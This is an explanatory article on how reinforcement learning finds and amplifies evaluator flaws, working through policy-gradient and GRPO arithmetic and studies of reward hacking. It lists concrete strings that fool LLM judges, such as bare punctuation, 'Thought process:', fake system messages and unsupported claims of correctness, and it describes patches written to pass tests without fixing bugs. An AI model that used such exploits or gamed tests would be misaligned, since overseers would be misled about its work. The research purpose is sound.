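# How reinforcement learning and search find evaluator exploits: sampling, entropy bonuses, best-of-n selection and inference-time search

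## What changes when a model is scored on outputs it produced itself?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model tries different actions, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, since about 2019, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a video game, the score may be the points the player earns. For a language model, it often comes from a second model that rates the answers, or from software tests that a piece of code must pass.

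All of these scorers make mistakes, and training can steer a model towards the outputs they score wrongly. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of around 60 cases. This can happen without the model planning it or knowing that a scorer exists, largely because of where the training examples come from.

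### A fixed list of examples

Most machine learning works from a list that somebody drew up beforehand. Take a language model and *N* pairs, each a question *x* and an answer *y* that the model should learn to give. The model has a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. For any question it assigns a probability π_θ(*y* | *x*) to every possible answer. A loss function condenses the mismatch between the model and the list into one number, and the usual choice is

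$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss is zero if the model gives every listed answer a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Its gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. A training step moves every parameter a short way downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

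Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

However the model's behavior changes during training, each pass uses the same list of pairs, and each pair keeps its weight of 1/*N* in the average.

### A policy and its evaluator

Reinforcement learning needs no list of right answers. The field's word for the model is *policy*: a probability distribution over outputs, or actions, for each input. The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the score, and the *reward* is the number it returns for an output. Training tries to raise the average reward,

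$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big]$$

which reads: draw a question *x* from a set *D*, let the policy draw an answer *y*, score it, and average over many draws. In the loss above, θ affected only how well the model matched the listed answers. In *J* it also decides which answers there are to score.

Programmers often write the two kinds of training with nearly identical code, which hides the difference. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a page from the company's reinforcement learning course, warns that the quantity labeled "loss" in reinforcement learning code is not a loss in the ordinary sense, because the data must come from the most recent version of the policy. After one step on a batch of data, the number is no longer connected to performance, and it can keep falling without limit while the policy gets much worse.

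Training on outputs drawn from the current policy is called *on-policy sampling*. The policy produces a batch of outputs, the evaluator scores them, an update raises the probability of those that scored well, and the updated policy produces the next batch. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes the simplest version of the method, in which all exploration comes from this sampling. The policy tends to become less random during training because each update pushes it towards rewards it has already found, so it can get stuck in mediocre behaviour.

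### Proxy scores, true scores and exploits

The *proxy score* is the number the evaluator returns. The *true score* is the quality its designers wanted it to measure, which is usually impractical to measure for every output. Even the small research runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) each had 76,800 outputs to score. An *exploit* is an output that gets a high proxy score because the evaluator is wrong about it.

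Careful design narrows the gap between the two scores, but there is a formal reason to doubt that it can close the gap. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy score and lower the expected true score. The 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (every possible way of assigning probabilities to actions), a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. A model can't learn anything from a constant reward. The result is less discouraging than it sounds because a training run visits only a tiny part of that set, so the remaining question is which part it visits.

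Different kinds of evaluator tend to fail in different ways. A hand-written rule fails where its wording leaves out part of what the designer intended. In a robot task from Krakovna and colleagues' collection, an arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the rule rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block upside down. Human raters fail on what they cannot see. A simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping it. A learned reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences to predict new ones, picks up the raters' blind spots and makes new errors on unfamiliar inputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) names length bias, a tendency towards longer answers, as one of the unexpected difficulties of this kind of training.

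Code can pass an incomplete test suite and still be wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug for 49 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for coding models. On 22.4% of these tasks, a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. One such patch set the required security variables only for the exact file names that appeared in the test. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure rose to 57.8%. Both models could see the tests and were trying to exploit them, so these figures indicate how common exploitable tests are, but are weak evidence of how often a policy would find an exploit by chance.

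Language models that act as judges make stranger-looking errors. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that see a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and reply yes or no, by giving them "answers" with no content. On some datasets GPT-4o accepted bare punctuation such as a colon up to 35% of the time, and two large open models, LLaMA3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accepted the words "Thought process:" in 60% to 90% of cases. Newer judges can be much harder to fool this way. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 such strings on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from 2026, and it accepted essentially one.

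Most of these errors are systematic, which matters a good deal for training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, contrasts them with random noise. If an evaluator flips its verdict at random on some fraction of outputs, the flips cancel out over many samples, and Zhang cites experiments in which training tolerated up to 15% of such noise with little loss. But a weak test suite passes the same wrong program every time it appears, so training keeps rewarding that program.

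### One flaw, two uses

Suppose an evaluator grades answers to mathematics questions correctly, except that it always accepts the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

Use it first as a labeller. Somebody collects 1,000 answers, one of which is the bare phrase. The evaluator marks each answer right or wrong, once, and a model trains on the marked set. The set contains one bad label, with a weight of one in a thousand. On the hundredth pass that weight is still one in a thousand, because nothing the model learns can add a second copy. (A fixed set can of course start out with far more bad labels than that, as Rajan found in two public sets of coding examples.)

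Suppose the same evaluator now rewards a policy's own samples, and the policy starts out producing the phrase once in 1,000 answers. In a simplified version of training, each round doubles the weight of every kind of answer the evaluator accepts, leaves the rejected kinds unchanged, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The table tracks the phrase in two situations, one where the questions are so hard that the policy never solves them and one where it starts by solving one in five.

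| Round | Weight of the bad label in the fixed set | Phrase's share of samples, questions never solved | Phrase's share of samples, one in five solved at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.17% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.44% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 51% | 0.50% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 97% | 0.50% |

When the policy can solve some of the questions, correct answers and the phrase both become more common, replacing rejected answers. They grow at the same rate, so correct answers still outnumber the phrase 200 to 1, and the phrase levels off at one answer in 201. When only the phrase earns a reward, it replaces all other answers.

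The table also applies only if the phrase appears in the samples. At a rate of one in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 samples has about a 37% chance of containing no copy of it (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and training on such a batch can't reinforce it. Lyu and colleagues state the general condition that a pattern gains only if the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. A pattern's *propensity* is the probability that the policy produces it, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of bad outputs of that kind that the evaluator accepts. Their product is the pattern's *exposure*, which here is 0.001 × 1, or an average of one rewarded exploit per 1,000 samples. The policy's propensity doesn't matter for the fixed set, because the number of copies of the phrase was fixed when the answers were collected.

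Evidence from real training runs is mixed. Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness in their judges because one of their own runs had collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), little more than openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them. This roughly matches the third column of the table. Zhang trained small coding models on 250 short Python tasks, rewarding them with the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which many incorrect programs passed. Over 400 training steps, the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat from the first steps in two model families and fell in the third.

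The arithmetic shows what on-policy training can do with a flaw, but it isn't a forecast. The kind of exploit may explain some of the difference. "Thought process:" works on any question, so every reward for it makes it more likely on every question. The wrong programs Zhang found looked like honest attempts that happened to pass thin tests. All 55 in the largest category were different, so a policy would have no single trick to repeat.

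### Choosing outputs and choosing states

In the example so far, the policy has chosen only its answers. The questions came from a fixed set, and a strange answer to one question didn't affect which question came next. Lambert describes the standard training of chat models in the same way, with one prompt and one completion making up a whole episode. A language model writes its answer token by token, with each token depending on the ones before, but the reward applies to the whole answer, so practitioners treat the answer as a single action.

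Many tasks have more steps than that. A robot moves and then has to move again from its new position. A coding agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, and if it has just deleted a file it must carry on without it. The situation at step *t* is the *state* *s_t*, the agent's choice is the action *a_t*, and a full run through the task is a *trajectory*, τ. Its probability is

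$$\Pr(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \times \pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\, p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \times \pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\, p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \times \cdots$$

where ρ₀ gives the odds of each starting state and *p* describes how the environment responds. The policy has no control over *p*. It cannot change what happens after a command runs. By choosing the command, though, it chooses which of the environment's responses it will meet, and therefore which states it will be in when the evaluator next gives it a score.

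When a model is scored on outputs it produced itself, one mistake can lead to others. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this problem for a learner that copies an expert, such as a program that learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. If the learner errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, its expected number of errors over *T* steps of its own driving can be as high as *T*²ε, rather than the *T*ε one might expect. With ε at one in a thousand and *T* at 100, that is 10 errors instead of 0.1. The number can grow this much because a single mistake can put the car somewhere the expert never went, where the learner has no examples to follow and makes further mistakes.

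Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act, records the states it reaches, asks the expert what to do in each one, and adds the answers to the training set. This works because the expert's advice is still good in unusual states. Reinforcement learning with a flawed evaluator also leads the policy into unusual states, but the evaluator may be least reliable there.

### The boat race

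OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a policy reaching such a place. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing.

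The trained agent found an isolated lagoon and stayed there instead of finishing the race. It turned in a wide circle and repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

The score was flawed from the start, since points never depended on finishing the race. This did little harm while the boat kept to the course, where collecting targets and moving forward largely went together. To exploit the flaw, the boat had to leave the course for the lagoon, stay until the first targets reappeared, and circle back in time to hit them. A recording of ordinary races would contain few such states, or none. OpenAI makes a similar point when it suggests learning from human demonstrations as a remedy. It argues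 that nearly everyone would try to complete the course, so a program that imitated people would do the same, but its post reports no test of this.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which gives an agent some reward along the way because a reward only at the finish is hard to learn from. In CoastRunners, the extra points made circling the lagoon a better policy than winning the race, so the learning algorithm had worked correctly. They add that when the reward is slightly wrong, a poorer algorithm might miss the intricate solution and end up closer to what the designers intended.

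## How does a sampled exploit get reinforced?

The CoastRunners agent could hardly have learned to circle the lagoon without first entering it by chance and scoring there. Most reinforcement learning for language models also depends on what the policy happens to try, because of how the update rule works.

### The policy gradient

Take a single question *x*. The average reward is a sum over every answer the policy could give:

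$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Training needs the gradient of *J*. The score of a given answer does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(x, y)$$

No computer can add this up directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Lambert gives the standard way round the problem, the log-derivative trick. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting this gives

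$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The sum has become an average over the policy's own answers, and a program can estimate an average by sampling. It draws *B* answers, scores them, and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} r(x, y_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

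Moving the parameters in the direction of ∇log π_θ(*y_i* | *x*) makes *y_i* more likely, and the reward sets how far they move.

The same steps work for a task with many actions. The logarithm turns the probability of a trajectory from a product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the environment's responses don't depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, leaving the sum of ∇log π_θ(*a_t* | *s_t*) over the actions taken. The method therefore needs no model of the environment. It needs no model of the evaluator either, because it uses only the numerical reward, so a test suite, a judge or a hand-written rule can provide it.

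Practical methods also subtract a baseline *b*, such as the average reward, from every score. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The *advantage* is the reward minus the baseline, *r* − *b*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

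An update computed from 256 samples has one term per sample, so an exploit that was not sampled contributes nothing, however high the evaluator would have scored it. The exact gradient does include a term for the exploit, weighted by its propensity. If that propensity is one in a million, the sampled estimate gives the exploit zero weight in nearly every batch and, on rare occasions, the full weight of one sample.

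### When the evaluator has a slope

Some evaluators allow a more direct method. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise *z* and removes it over a series of steps until an image remains. For a fixed *z* the image is a definite function of the parameters, *y* = *f*_θ(*z*). If the evaluator is a neural network that scores images, a program can differentiate through the score itself:

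$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[ \left( \frac{\partial f_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta} \right)^{\!\top} \nabla_y\, r(y) \right]$$

The policy gradient uses one number from the evaluator per sample. Differentiating through the evaluator instead gives the gradient ∇_y *r*, which has 786,432 components for a 512 by 512 colour image. Each component measures how the score changes with a small change in one colour value, whether or not a person would find the new image better. If the evaluator slightly overrates a kind of grain, the gradient at a clean image already points towards that grain, so training can add it before any sample contains it.

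ReFL, an early method of this type, passes the gradient through one randomly chosen denoising step. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes using ReFL with ImageReward, a model trained on human ratings of images. The ImageReward score rose quickly, and the generator learned to produce over-detailed pictures full of high-frequency noise.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, liken this to an adversarial attack, in which a small change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong label. They measured the sharpness of the reward around the generated images, or how far the score can drop after a small change to the pixels. While they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against one preference model, HPSv2, greater sharpness correlated with lower scores from two others, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). All three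 are learned models, so the result shows the trained score diverging from other proxies and is only indirect evidence about human taste.

The gradient of a judge's score describes only how the score changes near the current output. It would not reveal an isolated flaw such as the judge's response to "Thought process:", because the score does not rise gradually towards that phrase. Gradients also cannot pass back through text, because words are discrete, and a test suite is not differentiable.

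Sampling can estimate the slope of a score that varies smoothly. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that generates two slightly different images from the same starting noise, scores both, and pushes the model along the difference between them, weighted by the difference in reward. The method uses only the evaluator's scores, so hiding the evaluator's gradient gives little protection against errors that vary smoothly. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, describes extreme saturation and visual noise as common results of training against imperfect reward models, and counts rule-based rewards among the vulnerable ones.

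### From one sample in a thousand to most of them

How quickly does an exploit grow once the policy has started to draw it? The simplest case has two possible outputs, an ordinary answer and an exploit. The policy stores one number for each, a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the two logits into probabilities. The exploit's probability is

$$p = \frac{e^{\theta_E}}{e^{\theta_E} + e^{\theta_O}}$$

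where θ_E is the exploit's logit and θ_O the ordinary answer's. Let the exploit earn *D* more reward than the ordinary answer, so that the average reward is a constant plus *Dp*. Raising θ_E increases *p* at the rate *p*(1−*p*), and raising θ_O decreases it at the same rate. Under very small training steps the logits therefore move as

$$\theta_E' = D\,p(1-p), \qquad \theta_O' = -D\,p(1-p)$$

with the prime marking the rate of change per unit of training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate). The probability responds to the gap between the logits:

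$$p' = p(1-p)\,(\theta_E' - \theta_O') = 2D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

One factor of *p* arises because the policy must sample the exploit before it can earn the reward. The other arises because raising a logit by a given amount changes a small probability less than one near one half. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) derive the same term in *Ray Interference*, a study of why reinforcement learning stalls, and attribute the extra factor to on-policy sampling. If a trainer instead supplied the exploit as the correct answer every time, the growth rate would be 2*p*(1−*p*)², and an exploit that began as one in a thousand outputs would make up half of them after about 4 units of time.

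On-policy, it takes about 500. While *p* is small, *p*′ is close to 2*Dp*², and the solution of that equation from a starting value *p*₀ is

$$p(t) \approx \frac{p_0}{1 - 2D\,p_0\,t}$$

The denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/(2*Dp*₀), which marks the takeoff. With *D* = 1 that is 500 units from a start of 0.001 and 5,000 from a start of 0.0001. The exact equation gives nearly the same times:

| Exploit's share of outputs | Time reached, starting at 0.1% | Time reached, starting at 0.01% |
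|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 4,502 |
| 1% | 452 | 4,955 |
| 10% | 500 | 5,002 |
| 50% | 506 | 5,009 |
| 90% | 513 | 5,015 |

The exploit would be almost invisible for most of this run. About 90% of the wait is over by the time it makes up 1% of outputs, and it later rises from 10% to 90% of outputs in 13 units.

Making the exploit ten times rarer makes the wait ten times longer here, whereas it would add three or four rounds in the earlier table, where each round doubled the weight of every accepted answer. Experiments favour the longer wait, at least for GRPO, since Lyu and colleagues found that exploitation began after a time roughly proportional to one over exposure.

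If the evaluator accepts the exploit at a false-positive rate *f* and never accepts the ordinary answer, then *D* = *f*, and the takeoff time is 1/(2 × exposure). If it accepts ordinary answers at a rate *q*, then *D* = *f* − *q*. For example, if a judge wrongly accepts a string 30% of the time, then *D* = 0 on questions where it already accepts 30% of the policy's normal answers, and the string gains nothing.

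When a third output is possible, a policy can spend thousands of iterations on the honest answer before it moves to the exploit. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) is about convergence, but it contains a small example that can be read as a competition between an exploit and honest work. Three outputs, which we can call the exploit, the honest answer and the failure, earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy fails 94% of the time at the start. If it initially produces the exploit 5% of the time and the honest answer 1%, it settles close to the exploit within about 100 iterations. If those two figures are swapped, it goes to the honest answer first and needs more than 7,000 iterations to leave it.

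Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain the delay. Each logit moves at a rate equal to its output's probability times its advantage. Frequent failures pull the average reward down, so the honest answer has a large advantage as well as a higher probability than the exploit, and its logit rises faster at first. Once the policy usually answers honestly, the exploit is rare and only 0.1 better than what the policy already does, so its logit rises slowly. Learning to answer honestly early in a run can therefore hold off an exploit for a long time, though in this example the exploit eventually takes over.

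### The first draw

The curves above treat training as if each step averaged over infinitely many samples. A real run draws a finite number, so a rare exploit may never appear. An exploit with propensity *p* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in *n* independent samples. In the 76,800 samples of one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, an exploit with a propensity of one in 10,000 is practically certain to appear. At one in 100,000 the chance is about 54%, and at one in a million about 7%. In a run a hundred times larger, the one-in-a-million exploit would also be almost certain to appear, so a small pilot run that shows no exploit is weak evidence about a large one. Anything that makes rare outputs more common, as an entropy bonus may, also raises the chance that an exploit appears.

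Sampling an exploit once is usually not enough for the policy to learn it. In one run, Lyu and colleagues planted no exploits and used a judge they knew was easy to fool. The policy produced only five answers of the suspicious kinds in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never took hold.

### A lone success in a group of eight

The size of each reward matters as well as the number. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a method introduced with the DeepSeekMath model that has become especially common for training reasoning. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer *i* is

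$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The same advantage applies to every token in the answer.

Consider a group of eight in which the evaluator accepts a fraction *q* of the answers, giving them 1 and the others 0. The mean is *q*, so an accepted answer lies 1 − *q* above it. The sample variance is 8*q*(1−*q*)/7. Dividing 1 − *q* by the square root of that gives

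$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

| Accepted answers out of eight | Reward above the mean | GRPO advantage of an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.35 |

In a group of eight samples, subtracting the mean already gives a lone success a larger advantage than it would have as one of seven successes. Dividing by the standard deviation nearly triples the lone success's advantage, from 0.875 to 2.47. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum normalised advantage as √*G* − 1/√*G* for a group of size *G*, so it rises to 3.75 for a group of sixteen.

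When the evaluator rejects all eight answers in a group, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the policy. Suppose the policy can't solve a certain question but produces an exploit once in 1,000 answers. Then about 99.2% of its groups on that question have no effect. The other 0.8% contain the exploit, nearly always in just one answer. Each of these groups reinforces the exploit with the largest advantage the method can assign, so the exploit is all the policy can learn from that question.

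Lyu and colleagues measured how the advantage of an accepted answer varied with problem difficulty. During the first ten steps, the judges that were easy to fool accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard mathematics problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one, a ratio of about 2.6. All the exploitation in their main runs occurred on the hard problems, but the two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole reason.

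A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation. Lambert points out a drawback, which is that a single correct answer among many failures can be the example most worth learning from. But the update uses the same reward for an honest breakthrough and an exploit, so any rule that boosts a lone success boosts both.

GRPO also uses clipping to limit how much a batch can reinforce a token. Training programs often take several gradient steps on one batch, and once a rewarded token has become more likely by a set proportion, commonly 20%, further steps on that batch stop pushing its probability up. A token can therefore rise from 50% to about 60%, but from 0.1% to only about 0.12%. Chen and colleagues note that this allows larger absolute gains for tokens that were already likely. Clipping should therefore slow the reinforcement of a rare exploit, but perhaps not by much,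 because they found that it usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens in GRPO training.

### Outputs the policy has never drawn

The two-output calculation gives every output its own logit and considers one question at a time. With separate logits and advantages that sum to zero over the group, the logit of an output outside the group does not move at all. Real policies are different, because one set of parameters produces every answer to every question. A training step on question *c* also changes the probability of some answer *y*′ to another question *c*′. For a small step the change is approximately

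$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid c') \approx \eta\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid c')^{\top}\, \nabla J_c(\theta)$$

where *J_c* is the average reward on question *c*. The policy need never have drawn *y*′. What matters is whether the parameter changes that help on *c* also make *y*′ more likely.

Schaul and colleagues' small model makes it possible to put numbers on this. They study two questions, each with its own parameter, plus one parameter that both share. Adapt it so that the same exploit works on both questions, and the exploit's probability on question B grows as

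$$p_B' = 2p_B^2(1-p_B)^2 + p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)$$

The last term is the contribution from question A. Suppose the exploit starts at 1% of outputs on A and 0.01% on B. Without the shared parameter, it would need about 5,000 units to reach half of the outputs on B. With the shared parameter, it needs only about 130, because A's contribution is at first about 50 times as large as B's own.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, observed this kind of spread in a real system, though for a wanted skill rather than an exploit. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after training with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. An object detector scored whether each picture matched its prompt. On 31 prompts asking for a spatial arrangement, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, the original model failed all 32 attempts at each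 prompt. The trained model succeeded 93% of the time, though none of these prompts had appeared in its training. On 11 of them, the original model had failed even with 128 attempts, and the trained model succeeded 92% of the time.

Their explanation is that the original model mostly ignored the words describing position, so successes on some prompts corrected a fault that affected many. They did not measure whether the gradients from different prompts line up in this way, and the evidence comes from one base model and one training method. On the other skills in the benchmark, prompts the original model had never solved reached only 31% on average. Improvement also spread slowly. In a smaller run trained only on spatial prompts, the never-solved prompts were still at 3% to 4% after 26,000 images. After 78,000, they had reached 45% where both objects had appeared in training and 14% where neither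 had.

By this reasoning, a few rewards on hard questions could be enough to teach a model to use an all-purpose exploit such as "Thought process:" on easy questions too.

Rewarding related behaviour can also make an exploit more likely before the policy has ever sampled it. The probability of a text answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a policy opens with "Thought process:" in 10% of its answers and stops right after the phrase in one of every 10,000 of those. The probability of the bare phrase is then one in 100,000. If training on other questions rewards short answers and makes early stopping ten times more likely, that probability rises to one in 10,000, even though the policy has not yet earned any reward from the judge's flaw. The chance that the exploit appears at least once in 76,800 samples rises from about 54% to near certainty.

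Partial credit can do something similar. The reward in Zhang and Liu's experiments gave separate credit for drawing the right number of each object and for placing them correctly. Even a group in which every picture had the wrong arrangement could therefore push the model towards drawing both objects, which it must do before it can arrange them. An exploit with several parts could develop in the same way if the evaluator rewarded each part separately.

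Sharing parameters does not always help an exploit get reinforced. In Schaul and colleagues' original model, the two questions need opposite answers, so learning one undoes progress on the other, and the slower one may not improve until the faster one is nearly learned. An exploit that conflicts with a skill the policy is learning could be delayed in the same way. Proofs that assume separate logits may also fail to hold when parameters are shared. Mei and Osband prove that their modified policy gradient always reaches the best policy when every situation has its own parameters, but they also construct a case with shared parameters in which it can get stuck at a worse one.

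Training can also change a policy by chance. Flow-GRPO reinforces whatever random perturbations accompanied a high score, and McAllister and colleagues argue that most of each update is noise unrelated to the reward. Features that the reward does not constrain, such as image style, then drift. If the same holds for text, drift could raise or lower a policy's propensity for an exploit long before the evaluator has scored an example of it.

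## Which evaluator flaws does a training run find first?

The growth calculation for a single exploit uses two numbers, the policy's propensity to produce it and the evaluator's false-positive rate. Real evaluators have many flaws, each with its own pair of numbers. If the time before an exploit takes off is inversely proportional to its exposure, the exploit with the highest exposure should spread first, even when the evaluator has a worse flaw that the policy rarely exploits. Lyu and colleagues designed their experiments to test this, and recorded the exposure of every pattern before training.

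### Fourteen flaws in the same judge

They used 14 kinds of worthless answer that language-model judges had accepted in earlier studies. These include a lone punctuation mark, random characters, a single verdict word, an unsupported claim that the answer is correct, text posing as a system message, and an opening phrase with no reasoning after it. To measure a judge's false-positive rate, they submitted an example of each kind as the answer to 471 mathematics problems and counted how often the judge marked it correct. To measure the policy's propensity to produce each kind, they sampled 4,000 of its answers and counted how many were of that kind.

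The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. It rarely gave such answers unprompted, with only 19 of the 14 kinds in 174,760 samples. At 256 answers per training step, even a judge that accepted all 14 kinds would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 of them per step on average. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the doses, so that each kind made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. Each flaw could then be tested at a low, a medium and a high propensity.

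The main experiment had 36 runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine used three more judges on hard problems, and three were controls with nothing planted. Each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. A separate rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct, but its results never reached the policy. Every ten steps, the policy answered a set of test problems. Exploitation counted as starting when accepted wrong answers of one kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

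Exploitation began in 12 runs, all on hard problems with planted answers. The table compares four ways of predicting what the policy would exploit. The last column gives the AUROC of each measure across the 24 crossed runs. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a pattern the policy went on to exploit above one it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Prediction based on | First exploit named correctly, out of 12 runs | AUROC |
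|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot name a pattern | 0.379 |

The judge that was more accurate on ordinary answers was exploited more often. Other researchers had fine-tuned this judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, from the other one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to check answers. Its accuracy on ordinary answers was 97.9%, against 93.3% for the original model, but it accepted the lone punctuation mark on 63% of problems, while the original did so on only 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

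The false-positive rate alone has a respectable AUROC, partly because one of the four judges accepted almost nothing, so no policy had anything to exploit. The planted doses also differed by a factor of only about 13. Natural propensities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so the false-positive rate alone would probably predict less well for them.

Among the 12 first exploits, doubling the exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before the exploit took hold (the log-log slope was −1.03). By the time each exploit took hold, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded copies of its pattern. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded answers per step took hold within the 300 steps.

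### When the two factors disagree

In the main runs the planted answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is a great deal. Lyu and colleagues followed up with six runs that planted only two patterns each, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose the pairs so that one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. These are three of the six runs, one for each pair:

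| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Expected rewards per step | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of special authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| | Unsupported claim of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Not within 300 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone punctuation mark | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| | Opening phrase, no reasoning | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
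| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupported claim of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Not within 300 steps |

The pattern with the higher exposure took hold first in all six runs. In the first two pairs, the policy produced that pattern more often, and in the third, the judge accepted it more often.

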